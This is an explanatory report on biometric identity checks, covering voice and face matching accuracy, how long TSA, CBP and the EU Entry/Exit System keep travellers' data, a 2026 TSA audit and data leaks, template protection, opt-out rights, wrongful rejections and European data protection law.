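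Across all 12 models, the equal error rate rose from 8.3 per cent when people spoke neutrally at both enrolment and login to 25.6 per cent when they enrolled in a neutral voice and later sounded fearful. The emotions were acted, and a bank's own system should be more accurate than the average of these models. Still, a bank most needs to recognise customers when they have just discovered a theft, and they are likely to sound upset then.

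Callers may be both upset and on a noisy line. Suppose noise alone raises an error rate from 5 to 8 per cent, and emotion alone raises it from 5 to 10 per cent. If the effects simply add up, the rate with both should be 13 per cent. For the speaker-trained models, the actual error rate averaged less than 1 percentage point above such predictions. In individual cases it ranged from 6 points below to 14 points above, so a buyer has to test the combinations that its callers will produce. Kamel and colleagues caution that they could not confirm that all the comparisons used properly matched recordings.

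Several studies have found that accuracy differs between groups of speakers. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, examined a widely used academic test and found that the software performed worse for women and for people from outside the United States, though nationality is only a rough guide to accent. *CO-VADA* (2025) lists further problems in speech software generally, including more errors with some accents, children, older people and people with speech disorders. Much of that evidence concerns recognising words rather than speakers, but it matters for a bank that checks both the words and the voice when callers repeat a phrase.

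Equal error rates can understate this gap, because a tester who calculates one for women and another for men uses a different threshold for each. Two groups with the same equal error rate could still have quite different error rates at a bank's single threshold. To check whether its voice login is fair, a bank should measure false accepts and false rejects for each group at the threshold it uses, on its own telephone lines.

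## What happens to the data that a check collects?

What happens to a traveller's photograph depends on who took it and often on the traveller's citizenship. TSA normally deletes it within seconds, while the US government may keep a foreign visitor's photograph for up to 75 years. A phone that unlocks with a face does not send the picture to anyone. In two large leaks, thieves took data from a contractor in 2019 and from an identity company in 2026. An agency's deletion rules do not cover the copies these companies hold.

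### How long each system keeps a face

| Check | What the operator holds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey on a phone | No biometric data; the template stays on the phone | Not applicable |
| TSA's CAT-2 | Live photograph and ID photograph | Until the check ends |
| TSA's Touchless ID | Photographs, name and passport details | Up to 24 hours after scheduled departure |
| CBP, US citizens | Photograph | Until CBP confirms citizenship, at most 12 hours |
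| CBP, other travellers | Photograph | Up to 14 days in CBP's cloud, and up to 75 years in a DHS database |
| EU Entry/Exit System (EES) | Face image and four fingerprints | Three years, or five after an overstay |

TSA has little reason to keep anything from a CAT-2 check, because the reference photograph is on the traveller's ID. The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2023), a retention schedule for TSA, requires the agency to destroy both photographs once the check ends. TSA keeps more from Touchless ID checks, storing names and passport details for up to a day after departure in case passengers have to go through security again. CBP, which does the matching, deletes its copies of the photographs within 12 hours.

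Tests are an exception. TSA says it occasionally keeps photographs to measure accuracy, and that it puts up signs when it does. In a field demonstration of Touchless ID, TSA sent live photographs, passport numbers and match results to DHS researchers, who had 180 days to delete them. TSA says it anonymised the data first, but if the researchers could still use the faces to test a matcher, the people could also be identified from them.

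CBP's current rules are in DHS's regulation *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), which lets CBP photograph every non-citizen who enters or leaves the country, whatever their age. CBP deletes a US citizen's photograph as soon as it confirms citizenship, although a network fault can delay deletion by up to 12 hours. It keeps other travellers' photographs in its own cloud for up to 14 days, partly to check how well the matching works.

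CBP also sends non-citizens' photographs to IDENT, the main DHS biometric database, which keeps some records for up to 75 years. IDENT also holds records on US citizens who join Global Entry.

DHS can keep a foreign traveller's photograph for hours or for a lifetime, depending on the checkpoint. If a foreign member of PreCheck uses Touchless ID, CBP deletes the photographs within 12 hours, as it does for a citizen. If the same person boards an international flight through a CBP face check, CBP sends the photograph to IDENT, although the same service does the matching in both cases. A commenter on the regulation asked whether CBP could delete the photograph and keep only a record of the crossing. DHS answered that it could not, because the law requires a system that compares biometric data.

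The EES keeps data for years because its purpose is to work out who has overstayed. EUR-Lex's *The European Union’s Entry/Exit System*, an official summary of the law, gives a limit of three years for people who leave on time and five for those who do not. According to the Croatian Ministry of the Interior's *Which data are collected by the EES*, the three years run from the last exit, so each trip restarts the period. Someone who takes a holiday in Spain every summer from 2026 to 2045 would have a face image and fingerprints on file until 2048. The system deletes records of individual trips earlier, three years after the border authority creates them, according to UODO's *Who has access to EES data and for what period?*, a guide from Poland's data protection authority.

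For overstayers, the five years run from the end of the permitted stay. The regulation's *Chapter V Retention and Amendment of the Data* also requires the system to warn governments three months before it erases an overstayer's data, so that they can act first. Data on certain relatives of EU citizens can be kept for only one year after they leave. The database is filling quickly. *El Sistema de Entrada y Salida está en pleno funcionamiento*, from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, reports more than 145 million entries and exits since the launch, though frequent travellers account for several each.

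### The 2026 audit of TSA

In September 2026 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal auditor, published a summary of an audit of TSA's face checks. A letter from the inspector general (DHS OIG, 2025) shows that the audit began in January 2025, two months after Senator Jeff Merkley asked for a review. By April 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 face-check machines at over 250 airports, according to *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

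The auditors found routine deletion to be in order. TSA's staff and machines deleted passengers' photographs promptly, as federal rules require.

*DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the company supplying the checkpoint machines could extract images of passports and driving licences without TSA's knowledge. It could do this while fixing faults or improving the software, according to *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small site critical of the agency. TSA had no policy on such access, kept no log of what left the system, and could not confirm that the supplier had deleted its copies. Nobody told the passengers. The auditors called this a "significant weakness", according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), an article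 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

Both findings can be true, because deletion removes the copy in the machine but not any copy that an engineer has already made. TSA could honestly tell a passenger that the machine had deleted a passport image and still not know whether another copy existed. There is no public evidence that the supplier misused any images, but without a log it would be hard to establish how many it took or to rule out misuse.

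TSA accepted all three recommendations on the supplier's access. The published summary lists one as still unresolved, which usually means that the auditors and the agency have not agreed on how to carry it out.

The inspector general also sent covert testers through checkpoints to see whether the technology catches false IDs. Learning how many impostors get through requires this kind of trial, but the government has classified the results. The public knows only that this part of the audit led to six recommendations and that TSA rejected one.

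In a separate report, also covered by Kimery (2026) in *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion*, the inspector general criticised TSA's control over who can access its computer systems. Wilkinson (2026), in *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*, reported that the weaknesses could let an attacker compromise networks and reach sensitive information. These weaknesses are a reason for concern about anything TSA stores, but they are not evidence that an intruder reached passengers' photographs.

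### Leaks in 2019 and 2026

Several years earlier, a subcontractor called Perceptics was helping CBP collect face images in a trial at the Anzalduas border crossing in Texas. Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* describes how an employee copied images onto an unencrypted USB drive and moved them to the company's network without CBP's knowledge. Hackers broke into that network in 2019. The breach exposed 184,000 face images, and at least 19 of them later appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers cannot reach.

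CBP blamed its subcontractor, Perceptics, for ignoring the contract, and no longer works with the company. Perceptics did break the rules, but CBP could not enforce a deletion rule on copies it did not know about. The 2026 audit found much the same problem at TSA seven years later.

A much larger leak in 2026 came from IDScan.net, a private company that verifies identity documents for other businesses. On 1 September the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of US and Canadian driving licences. Nexus gave away a scan of Krebs's own licence as a free sample. In *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, Krebs (2026) reports that more than 153 million licence scans were exposed.

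IDScan.net confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September. In *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, Smalley (2026) found that the notice did not give the number of people affected and that the company had set the page not to appear in search results.

The size of the IDScan breach is still unclear. *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that an official filing lists 13 million people, about a twelfth of the number of scans on sale. Businesses may have scanned the same licences many times, the sellers may have exaggerated, or the company may not have identified everyone yet.

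Stolen scans can help criminals pass the remote checks that banks and government services run. A scan of a genuine licence shows the owner's real name, licence number and photograph. A criminal can submit it for the document test and then needs only a convincing fake of the owner's face for the other two tests. A leak at one identity company can therefore weaken checks at a bank that has never dealt with that company.

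In November, members of both houses of Congress wrote to IDScan.net and four other identity companies, including ID.me and Persona, to ask how they store, share and delete data. Krebs also describes a study of more than two dozen suppliers of ID-checking kiosks, which found that many publish nothing about how they handle images or how long they keep them, and often leave these decisions to the businesses that buy or install the kiosks. Someone who puts a licence into such a kiosk may be unable to find out how long the scan will be kept.

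### The agencies' reply

TSA and CBP argue that they keep the risk small by collecting little and deleting it quickly. Simple arithmetic supports them. The number of photographs that a thief could steal at any moment is roughly the number taken each day multiplied by the number of days the operator keeps them. For a system that photographs 100,000 people a day, this gives:

| Each photograph kept for | Photographs on file |
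|---|---|
| 23 seconds (an average CAT-2 check) | 27 |
| 1 day | 100,000 |
| 14 days | 1.4 million |
| 3 years | 110 million |

A break-in at the first system would barely be news, even if its security were poor.

There is also some sign that TSA deletes travelers' data, as it says it does. In July 2026 a woman at a Houston airport suspected that the passenger behind her had taken her laptop at security. TSA told her it had no data identifying the passenger. In ABC13 Houston's *TSA says it doesn't store traveler information after security ID checks* (2026), a spokesman said the agency had never meant the information for law enforcement. One case proves little, but it does show a drawback of deletion, since TSA had no data to help the victim of a theft identify the suspect.

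DHS makes a similar argument for CBP, though it accepts that a breach is always possible. CBP encrypts the data, and airlines that take photographs at the gate must delete them as soon as they have sent them to CBP. CBP sends back only "match" or "no match" and a code for the passenger's booking, so an airline's systems hold less for a thief to take. By October 2025, CBP had assessed its partners 14 times and found none that kept photographs against the rules.

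DHS counts CBP's short retention periods among its main safeguards. They are a strong safeguard for US citizens but a much weaker one for everyone else, because they apply to copies in the matching service, while the copy in IDENT may be kept beyond the traveller's lifetime. IDENT held data on more than 250 million people in 2020, according to Roll Call, so a break-in there could be far more serious than the one at Perceptics. Retention periods also give no protection when a contractor keeps an unrecorded copy.

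### Stolen templates and stolen passwords

Customers can change a leaked password, but they can't change their face if a face template leaks, and other services will go on using that face to check their identity.

A template is also harder to store safely than a password. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse if the password is a good one. At login, the website hashes whatever the customer types and checks that the two hashes are identical. This does not work for faces, because two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same template, and even a tiny difference would produce a completely different hash. The matcher has to measure how close two templates are, so an ordinary system needs the templates themselves at the moment of comparison.

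Thieves can also use templates to link records. Suppose a dating site and a bank use the same face software and both lose their templates. A thief can compare the two sets and find the same person in both, even if the person used different names. Websites prevent such matching of passwords by mixing a different random value into each hash.

To open an account with a stolen template, a thief still has to turn it into something that a camera or the software behind it will accept, and get past any liveness test. The loss is worse for fingerprints and irises than for faces, which are easy to find online anyway. It is also worse when the template comes with a passport number and a list of journeys.

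### How much of a face can a thief rebuild?

TSA says that nobody can reverse-engineer its templates to recreate the original photograph, and DHS calls the templates in CBP's matching service irreversible. But Liguori describes face templates in general as invertible, and published research supports this view.

The attacker starts with many ordinary photographs, which need not include the victim. He runs them through the matching software and records the template that each one produces. He then trains a second neural network on these pairs to produce a picture from a template. When he gives this network a stolen template, it generates a picture of a face.

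Mai, Cao and colleagues tested whether face recognition software would accept faces rebuilt from stolen templates in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018). With the threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1 per cent, the software matched 95 per cent of the rebuilt faces with the photograph used to make the stolen template, and 58 per cent with a different photograph of the same person. The 95 per cent figure is relevant if the thief attacks the service he stole from, and the 58 per cent figure if he tries another service that uses the same software but has a different picture on file. A threshold as strict as those at passport gates would reduce both rates, but image generators have improved a great deal since 2018.

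The software matches the rebuilt picture to the owner's face, but the picture may not be a good likeness. A template is designed to exclude hair, glasses and lighting, so the network has to fill in those details without data from the template.

DHS says that the templates in CBP's service work only with one supplier's algorithm, which would prevent a thief from comparing them directly with templates from another product. But a photograph rebuilt from a template works with any product, and the supplier may well sell the software to other customers, one of whom could misuse it. The agencies' claim might still hold if they transform or encrypt the templates in a way that resists this attack, but DHS does not explain what makes the templates irreversible.

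The question has mattered less in practice than it might seem, because the thieves in 2019 stole photographs and those in 2026 stole licence scans, so they didn't need to rebuild anything.

### Protecting templates

A protected template should be useless for rebuilding the face, easy to replace after a leak, and impossible to link with the same person's template elsewhere. One approach is to distort the template before storing it, which Ratha, Connell and Bolle proposed in *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Biometrics-Based Authentication Systems* (2001). Researchers call the results cancelable templates. The system distorts each new sample in the same way and compares the distorted versions. After a leak, the operator chooses a new distortion and enrols people again.

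In a simple version, the system has a secret list of random directions *r*₁ to *rₘ*. For a template *a*, it stores one bit for each direction:

bit *i* = 1 if *rᵢ* · *a* > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Similar templates fall on the same side of most directions, so most of their bits match. If the angle between two templates is *θ* degrees, on average *θ*/180 of their bits will differ.

The protected version is less accurate because those bits vary by chance. Suppose that an unprotected matcher accepts any pair with a cosine of at least 0.4, which is an angle of about 66 degrees. The protected version then accepts any pair in which at most 37 per cent of the bits differ. Suppose also that two pictures of the same person have a cosine of 0.6 and pictures of two strangers have a cosine of 0, so the unprotected matcher makes no errors. On average, 30 per cent of the bits will differ for the same person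 and 50 per cent for strangers. With only 128 bits, the actual shares vary so much that the system would wrongly reject about 3 per cent of genuine pairs and accept about 0.2 per cent of pairs of strangers. With 1,024 bits, both kinds of error almost disappear.

More bits also reveal more about the face. A thief who has all 1,024 bits and the secret list can calculate a fairly close approximation of the original template and rebuild the face from it. An operator therefore has to give up some accuracy or some protection, or keep the list where the thief will not reach it.

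Reported error rates can be misleading for methods that give each customer a separate secret list. An impostor without the right list produces random bits and almost always fails, however poor the face matcher is. Kong, Cheung and colleagues showed in *An Analysis of BioHashing and Its Variants* (2006) that near-perfect results for one family of methods depended on assuming that nobody ever steals the customer's secret. In such a test, the secret keeps out most impostors, much as a password would. Buyers should ask for the error rates when the impostor has the secret.

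Encrypted matching avoids most of the loss in accuracy. Ordinary encryption protects a template in storage, but the software has to decrypt it before comparing it. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and a similarity score such as the cosine is mostly additions and multiplications. The server calculates an encrypted score that only the holder of the key can read.

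The main drawback of searching encrypted templates is the time it takes. In *HERS* (2022), Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti compressed the templates with little loss of accuracy and searched an encrypted gallery of 100 million in 500 seconds. A wait of about eight minutes would be acceptable for a visa office looking for duplicate applications, but not for a traveller at a gate. If the gallery holds only the passengers on one flight, the delay should not be a major obstacle. Encryption protects the templates only while the key is secure, and a thief could still take any original photographs the operator stores with them.

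### New uses for stored photographs

A one-to-one check needs no central collection of pictures, because the reference picture can stay on the passport or the phone. If the operator also deletes the live photograph, it has no stored pictures to search. A one-to-many system needs a gallery of stored pictures, which an agency can put to a new use by changing who has access, without asking anyone for another photograph.

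The Touchless ID gallery, for example, includes pictures that people supplied to get a passport. Members of PreCheck sign up for this use and probably find it convenient. Other new uses are less welcome. The news site 404 Media reported in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People, Leaked Emails Show* (2025) that US immigration officers were identifying people inside the country with a phone app. The app matched faces using the system that normally checks travellers as they enter and leave.

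TSA has promised not to use checkpoint photographs for law enforcement, but this covers only the pictures that TSA takes. The reference photographs remain in other agencies' databases under other rules. DHS allows certain federal agencies to search IDENT for purposes covered by its published notices, which also permit the use of biometrics to test new technology. In 2020 DHS shared IDENT data with the Pentagon and the Justice Department.

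The EU wrote secondary uses of EES data into the law from the start. Police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, may ask to consult the data to prevent or investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. A later amendment gave access to the authorities that screen arrivals at the external border, to look for security threats. In exceptional cases, governments may pass data to other countries or to bodies such as the Red Cross. There is a reasonable case for some of these uses, since a border record might well identify a murderer. But a visitor who gives four fingerprints to spend a week in Greece will have a record that the police can consult for years.

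Each new search can also wrongly match people who have nothing to do with it. Suppose that investigators search a database of 250 million people for someone who is not in it, using software with a false match rate of one in a million. If the comparisons are independent, the software will wrongly match about 250 people. Deleting a person's photographs from the database prevents such a match. Deletion is also the only protection that remains if a later government rewrites the rules on who can search the database.

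### What login signals reveal

Risk scoring needs a history of each customer's logins, but no photographs. A network address gives a rough location and often shows whether the person is at home, at work or abroad. Login times suggest when someone sleeps and whether they work nights. Two customers who regularly log in from the same network address at midnight probably live together.

The signals that work best for security also identify a customer most precisely, because few other people share them. If one person in 1,000 has her browser settings and one in 1,000 uses her network, and the two are unrelated, one in a million has both. Another company that collects the same signals could recognise her without a name or password.

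A website can sometimes single out a visitor by browser settings alone, but how often depends on which visitors are compared. *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (Eckersley, 2010) found that 84 per cent of about 470,000 browsers had a unique combination of settings. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) found that 34 per cent of some 2 million did. The first sample came from visitors to a website about online tracking, who were probably not typical, and the second from visitors to a popular French site.

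Hashing the signals protects them less than it seems to. The older and still common type of network address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thief with an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and find the match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. A service can also drop the last part of the address, which puts 256 neighbouring addresses into one group. This hides the exact connection, but an attacker whose address is in the same group will then look like the customer.

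Behavioural signals may reveal things that customers do not know about themselves. In *Computer Keyboard Interaction as an Indicator of Early Parkinson's Disease* (2016), Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues analysed the typing of 85 people, about half of whom had the disease. When their software compared one person who had Parkinson's with one who did not, it gave the higher score to the person with the disease 81 per cent of the time. That is too inaccurate for a diagnosis. A bank has no need to look for Parkinson's, but one that stores its customers' keystroke timings has the data to try, as does anyone who steals them.

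A service could limit these risks by keeping only the signals that improve its scores and deleting old logins, which become less useful as customers change phones and move house. But deleting old logins would hurt infrequent users, whom risk scoring already serves worst. If a service deletes its history after three months, a customer who logs in every six months will look new each time.

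## Can people refuse a check or correct its mistakes?

Passengers on US domestic flights may refuse the face photograph at security, although many do not know it. Most foreigners cannot refuse at the US border or when entering the 29 countries that use the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES). The harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the rejected person can quickly reach someone who can overrule the software. At an airport desk this usually takes minutes. Honest people have lost work and food because of mistaken checks in apps and ration shops.

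### Declining the TSA photograph

A traveller can refuse TSA's face scan by telling the officer before stepping in front of the camera. The machine still reads the ID, but the officer compares the photo with the traveller's face by eye. TSA says in its policy that this takes no longer and that travellers keep their place in line. According to *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026), travellers could still refuse in late November 2026, almost certainly without serious consequences.

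This right rests on TSA policy rather than a statute, so the agency could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The policy itself is uncertain, because in February 2025 DHS removed its directive on face recognition from its website without saying whether it still applied. DHS had not carried out the privacy review of TSA's programme that the directive required, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), a notice from the privacy group EPIC.

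The most detailed account of how the opt-out works in practice comes from the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a campaign group that wants TSA to halt its face checks. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 survey responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. About 99 per cent of respondents said no officer had told them they could decline, and more than half had seen no sign about it. Of the 187 who had seen a sign, 90 still felt they had received no clear information about the programme.

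The table shows what happened to the 411 people who said whether they had asked to opt out.

| Traveller's account | Number |
|---|---|
| Asked, and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked, and failed | 29 |
| Asked, but outcome unclear or not given | 13 |
| Did not ask: did not know it was possible | 83 |
| Did not ask: the camera scanned them first | 48 |
| Did not ask: uncomfortable or afraid of the consequences | 35 |
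| Did not ask: no reason given | 8 |

The survey also found that 130 of the 192 people who described how officers had treated them, or 67 per cent, reported poor treatment. More than half of all respondents gave no description, so the figure does not apply to everyone who opted out. The complaints ranged from sighs and scolding to false information. Twenty-three people said that officers had misinformed them, for example by telling them that the scan was mandatory or that they would go on a list. Another 27 said that officers had set them aside for extra manual screening, which in one case contributed to a missed flight.

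All the respondents chose to take part. AJL shared the survey through its own website, social media and newsletters, as part of a campaign that told travellers about their right to refuse. Travellers insulted by an officer had more reason to respond than those who walked straight through, so the share reporting poor treatment is probably higher than it would be among travellers in general.

But the survey probably understates the share of airline passengers who don't know they can refuse. More than half of the respondents asked to opt out, which can't be typical of passengers, and people who follow such a campaign should know their rights better than most. Even so, 83 of them did not know they could refuse. Some, however, may have answered the survey because they learned of the right only afterwards.

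The 99 per cent figure is the least surprising, because TSA relies mainly on signs to tell people they have a choice. Buolamwini and colleagues found that travellers were more likely to report seeing signs than before March 2024, but that officers were no more likely to mention the choice.

Staff of PCLOB, the privacy oversight board, did not rely on volunteers but also found that signs and officers often failed to make clear that people could opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. An officer told Senator Jeff Merkley, a leading critic of the programme, that opting out would delay him.

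PCLOB's staff also counted travellers' complaints to TSA. Only 97 mentioned face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024, or about one in 6,000 at TSA's usual rate of 2,000 reports a day. TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition, so travellers had no obvious way to report a problem with it, and the low count may not mean that few people mind.

Neither the complaints nor the survey can show what share of passengers have trouble refusing. TSA could find out by questioning a random sample of people just after security, or by sending testers who ask to opt out.

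PCLOB's staff recommended keeping the checks voluntary but did not call for a halt. The Washington Times (2025) described their report as a "relatively clean bill of health" because the report found that the software could match faces with documents better than human screeners. That description fairly summarizes the report's view of accuracy, but not of notice.

### Checks that travellers cannot refuse

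| Check | Who may refuse | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| TSA's CAT-2 | Everyone | An officer compares face and ID |
| CBP, US citizens | Everyone | An officer or airline agent examines the passport |
| CBP, other travellers | Nobody, if CBP requires the photograph | Possible refusal of entry, or a violation of immigration status |
| EU Entry/Exit System | Nobody whom the system covers | Refusal of entry |

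A Department of Homeland Security regulation that took effect on 26 December 2025 sets the US rules. It ended the photograph exemptions for children under 14 and people over 79, and it also covers permanent residents. A dual national who presents a foreign passport counts as a foreigner unless they show evidence of US citizenship.

If the camera or network fails, the regulation requires staff to check documents by hand. The missing photograph does not count as a refusal by the traveller.

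US citizens may refuse the photograph at the same gates, but they have had some of the same problems that AJL's respondents described at security. CBP acknowledges complaints from citizens who declined the photograph and then faced a second inspection or were told they could not board. It also acknowledges that some locations lacked adequate signs.

Visitors to Europe who refuse to give a photograph or fingerprints cannot enter, according to *New digital biometric entry exit system EES to visit Europe*, a Canadian guide from Legal Line. Children under 12 and people who physically cannot give fingerprints are exempt from fingerprinting.

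Visitors who cannot refuse can still ask to see, correct or delete their data. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) argues that such safeguards also make the system more reliable. The right to correction matters because the EES automatically calculates who has overstayed. If a border post switches the system off during a rush, as some did in 2026, the post may not record a visitor's exit, and the visitor can look like an overstayer on the next trip. EU border law lets travellers rebut this with evidence such as tickets, so keeping a boarding pass can help.

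### The arguments over compulsion

A right to refuse lets impostors avoid the face check and be checked by an officer instead. Suppose that the software misses 1 in 100 impostors and that an officer working alone misses 14 in 100, as Australian passport officers did in the 2014 experiment. If a tenth of impostors refuse the photograph, about 2.3 in 100 get through. If they all refuse, 14 in 100 get through, however accurate the software is.

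Making the check mandatory helps catch impostors only if officers look harder or ask for fingerprints when it flags someone. Otherwise they may let the impostor through. An agency could instead keep the opt-out and give the few people who use it a more careful manual check. TSA has less room to do this because it has promised that refusing won't take longer.

DHS argues that a passport and a name cannot prove who is carrying the document, and that the United States has never had a full system for confirming who leaves. It estimates that 853,955 people who arrived by air or sea overstayed in the 2022 financial year, or 3.67 per cent of those expected to depart. Confirming departures would make it easier to enforce the bans on return that overstayers can face. DHS also wants to photograph children so that it can link their childhood and adult records, which it says will help combat trafficking.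 Jacobs (2025), writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, makes a similar case in *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* and argues that uniform rules remove gaps that traffickers have used.

The evidence for these benefits is thin. DHS puts the net cost of the programme at about $70 million a year but gives no figure for the added security or the loss of privacy. In trials at departure gates, it identified "hundreds" of people who had been in the country without permission. That is far fewer than the estimated number of overstays, although the trials covered only some flights. DHS also produced that estimate without a full biometric exit system, so passenger records must already reveal many overstays.

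An agency also has less reason to fix a poor system when people are required to use it. If an airline's optional face gate often fails, the airline will see passengers choose the staffed desk instead. Foreign visitors have no such choice, so even the groups for whom the software works worst have to keep using it.

The case for mandatory checks is stronger at a border than at a domestic checkpoint, because a state needs to know who people are to decide whom to admit. Domestic passengers have a right to travel within their own country, and TSA has already screened their names. But the need to photograph people at the border doesn't by itself justify keeping the photographs for decades. CBP deletes US citizens' photographs soon after the check, and Congress could require the same for many foreign visitors while keeping the check mandatory.

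### Wrong rejections at a desk and in an app

CBP says that its software matches more than 98 per cent of travellers. On a flight of 300 people, up to six might need another check. An officer or airline agent looks at their passports, and at entry the officer can also take fingerprints. Most of these travellers should lose only a few minutes, but CBP accepts that it has improperly delayed some people after a mismatch. Travellers can complain to CBP's information centre or to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. A complaint may lead to a corrected record, but not in time for the traveller to catch the flight.

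Pa Edrissa Manjang delivered meals for Uber Eats in England. He regularly had to take a selfie in the app to prove that nobody else was using his account, with no officer present to turn to if the check failed. In 2021 Uber removed him from the platform after failed checks, citing "continued mismatches". Manjang, who is Black, brought a claim for race discrimination with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union. Uber settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, so no tribunal decided whether the software had discriminated against him. Uber said that its checks included human review and denied that the face check had caused him to lose access.

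Repeated checks can put honest workers at risk even when the software is very good. Suppose that an app asks for two selfies a day on 250 working days a year and has a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.14 per cent, the best result in NIST's test on visa and border photographs. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong rejection in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0014)^500 ≈ 50%.

With a false non-match rate of 1 per cent, it is over 99 per cent. A company that closed accounts after a single failure would therefore lock out many honest people.

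Waiting for several failures before acting does not protect workers whom the software repeatedly fails to recognise. If ten failures all come from the same poor reference photograph, they provide little more evidence of fraud than one. A reviewer needs different evidence, such as a video call or a passport, rather than the same two pictures.

From January 2023, people waiting in Mexico used the CBP One app to book an appointment at the US border, where they could ask for asylum. The app required a live photograph, and aid workers and lawyers soon reported that it often failed to accept the faces of Haitian and African applicants with dark skin. These reports do not give an error rate, and crashes and slow connections also stopped many people from booking. Appointments ran out quickly, so someone who spent an hour retrying the photograph could miss the chance to book that day.

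US rules introduced in May 2023 made most people who arrived without an appointment ineligible for asylum. The rules exempted people who couldn't use the app because of a serious technical failure or similar obstacle, but applicants had to prove this themselves. The government stopped using the app for appointments in January 2025.

Some people fail a face check before the software compares their face with another image. In *When Face Recognition Doesn't Know Your Face Is a Face* (2025), Matt Burgess of *Wired* interviewed people with facial differences caused by a birthmark, a genetic condition or surgery. One woman said the system at a Connecticut licensing office rejected photograph after photograph of her while other customers watched. Others had failed selfie checks for online services. The campaign group Face Equality International estimates that more than 100 million people live with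 a facial difference.

Taking another selfie will not help if the software does not recognize a person's face as a face. The service can help only by offering a way to prove identity without a face check, and by showing that option before the customer has failed many times.

### Fingerprints for food rations in India

The best evidence on how identity checks affect people who depend on them comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020), which reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The state was starting to require a fingerprint check before shops could hand over subsidised grain, to stop dealers from stealing it. The check used Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which gives each resident a number linked to fingerprints and other biometrics in a central database.

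The government introduced the check in some areas earlier than in others, in an order the researchers chose at random. About 15 million people across these areas were entitled to rations. Because the order was random, later differences between the areas show the effect of the check.

On its own, the check did not reduce theft, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the programme received 10 per cent less. They made up roughly a quarter of all households, so an overall average would show a loss of only 2 or 3 per cent and understate theirs.

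Theft probably continued because a fingerprint check shows who came to the shop but doesn't measure how much grain they took home. A dealer could check a customer's fingerprint and still hand over too little.

The state later began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them. Theft then fell sharply, but so did the amount that households received. The evidence on this second change is weaker because it was not part of the random design, but it suggests that data from identity checks can save public money while leaving some of the people the programme is meant to feed with less.

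The experiment also shows why a fingerprint reader's error rate is a poor guide to the harm caused by identity checks. Much of the loss fell on people with incomplete paperwork, who would have been turned away even if the reader had made no errors. A shop could have served them if it had another way to confirm identity and permission to use it.

### Consent and human review in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from using biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. The two most relevant exceptions here are the person's explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest.

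EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, so a person must be able to refuse without suffering for it. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. In February 2024 its data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure and several related trusts to stop using faces and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The staff had no real alternative, and few people feel free to refuse their employer.

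Governments can require a check by law instead of relying on consent. In *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a German who wanted a passport without giving fingerprints. The court agreed that applicants do not truly consent, because people need a passport to travel, but it upheld the requirement as a proportionate way to prevent illegal entry. It accepted that fingerprint matching makes mistakes, but noted that a mismatch leads only to a closer check, not automatic refusal. That reasoning supports compulsory checks at a staffed border much more than compulsory checks whose results nobody reviews.

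The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered optional face checks at airports in May 2024. Its opinion deals with airports and airlines that use faces to speed passengers through security, bag drop and boarding, and leaves out border control. The board compared four ways of storing the template:

| Where the template is stored | Who controls access | Can it comply with the GDPR? |
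|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's device | Passenger | Yes |
| Encrypted, in an airport database | Passenger, who alone holds the key | Yes |
| In an airport database | Airport | No |
| In the cloud | Airline or its supplier | No |

The board's positive answers depend on further safeguards. Consent does not make every system lawful. The board rejected the last two designs even for passengers who had agreed to them, because a less intrusive design could achieve much the same result. It also pointed out that EU law does not generally require airlines to check that the name on a boarding pass matches an ID. It said a face check would collect more data than necessary where nobody checks identity now.

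In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception in the GDPR for biometric verification when the data or the means of checking it stay under the person's sole control. The exception would fit the first two designs and the passkeys on people's phones.

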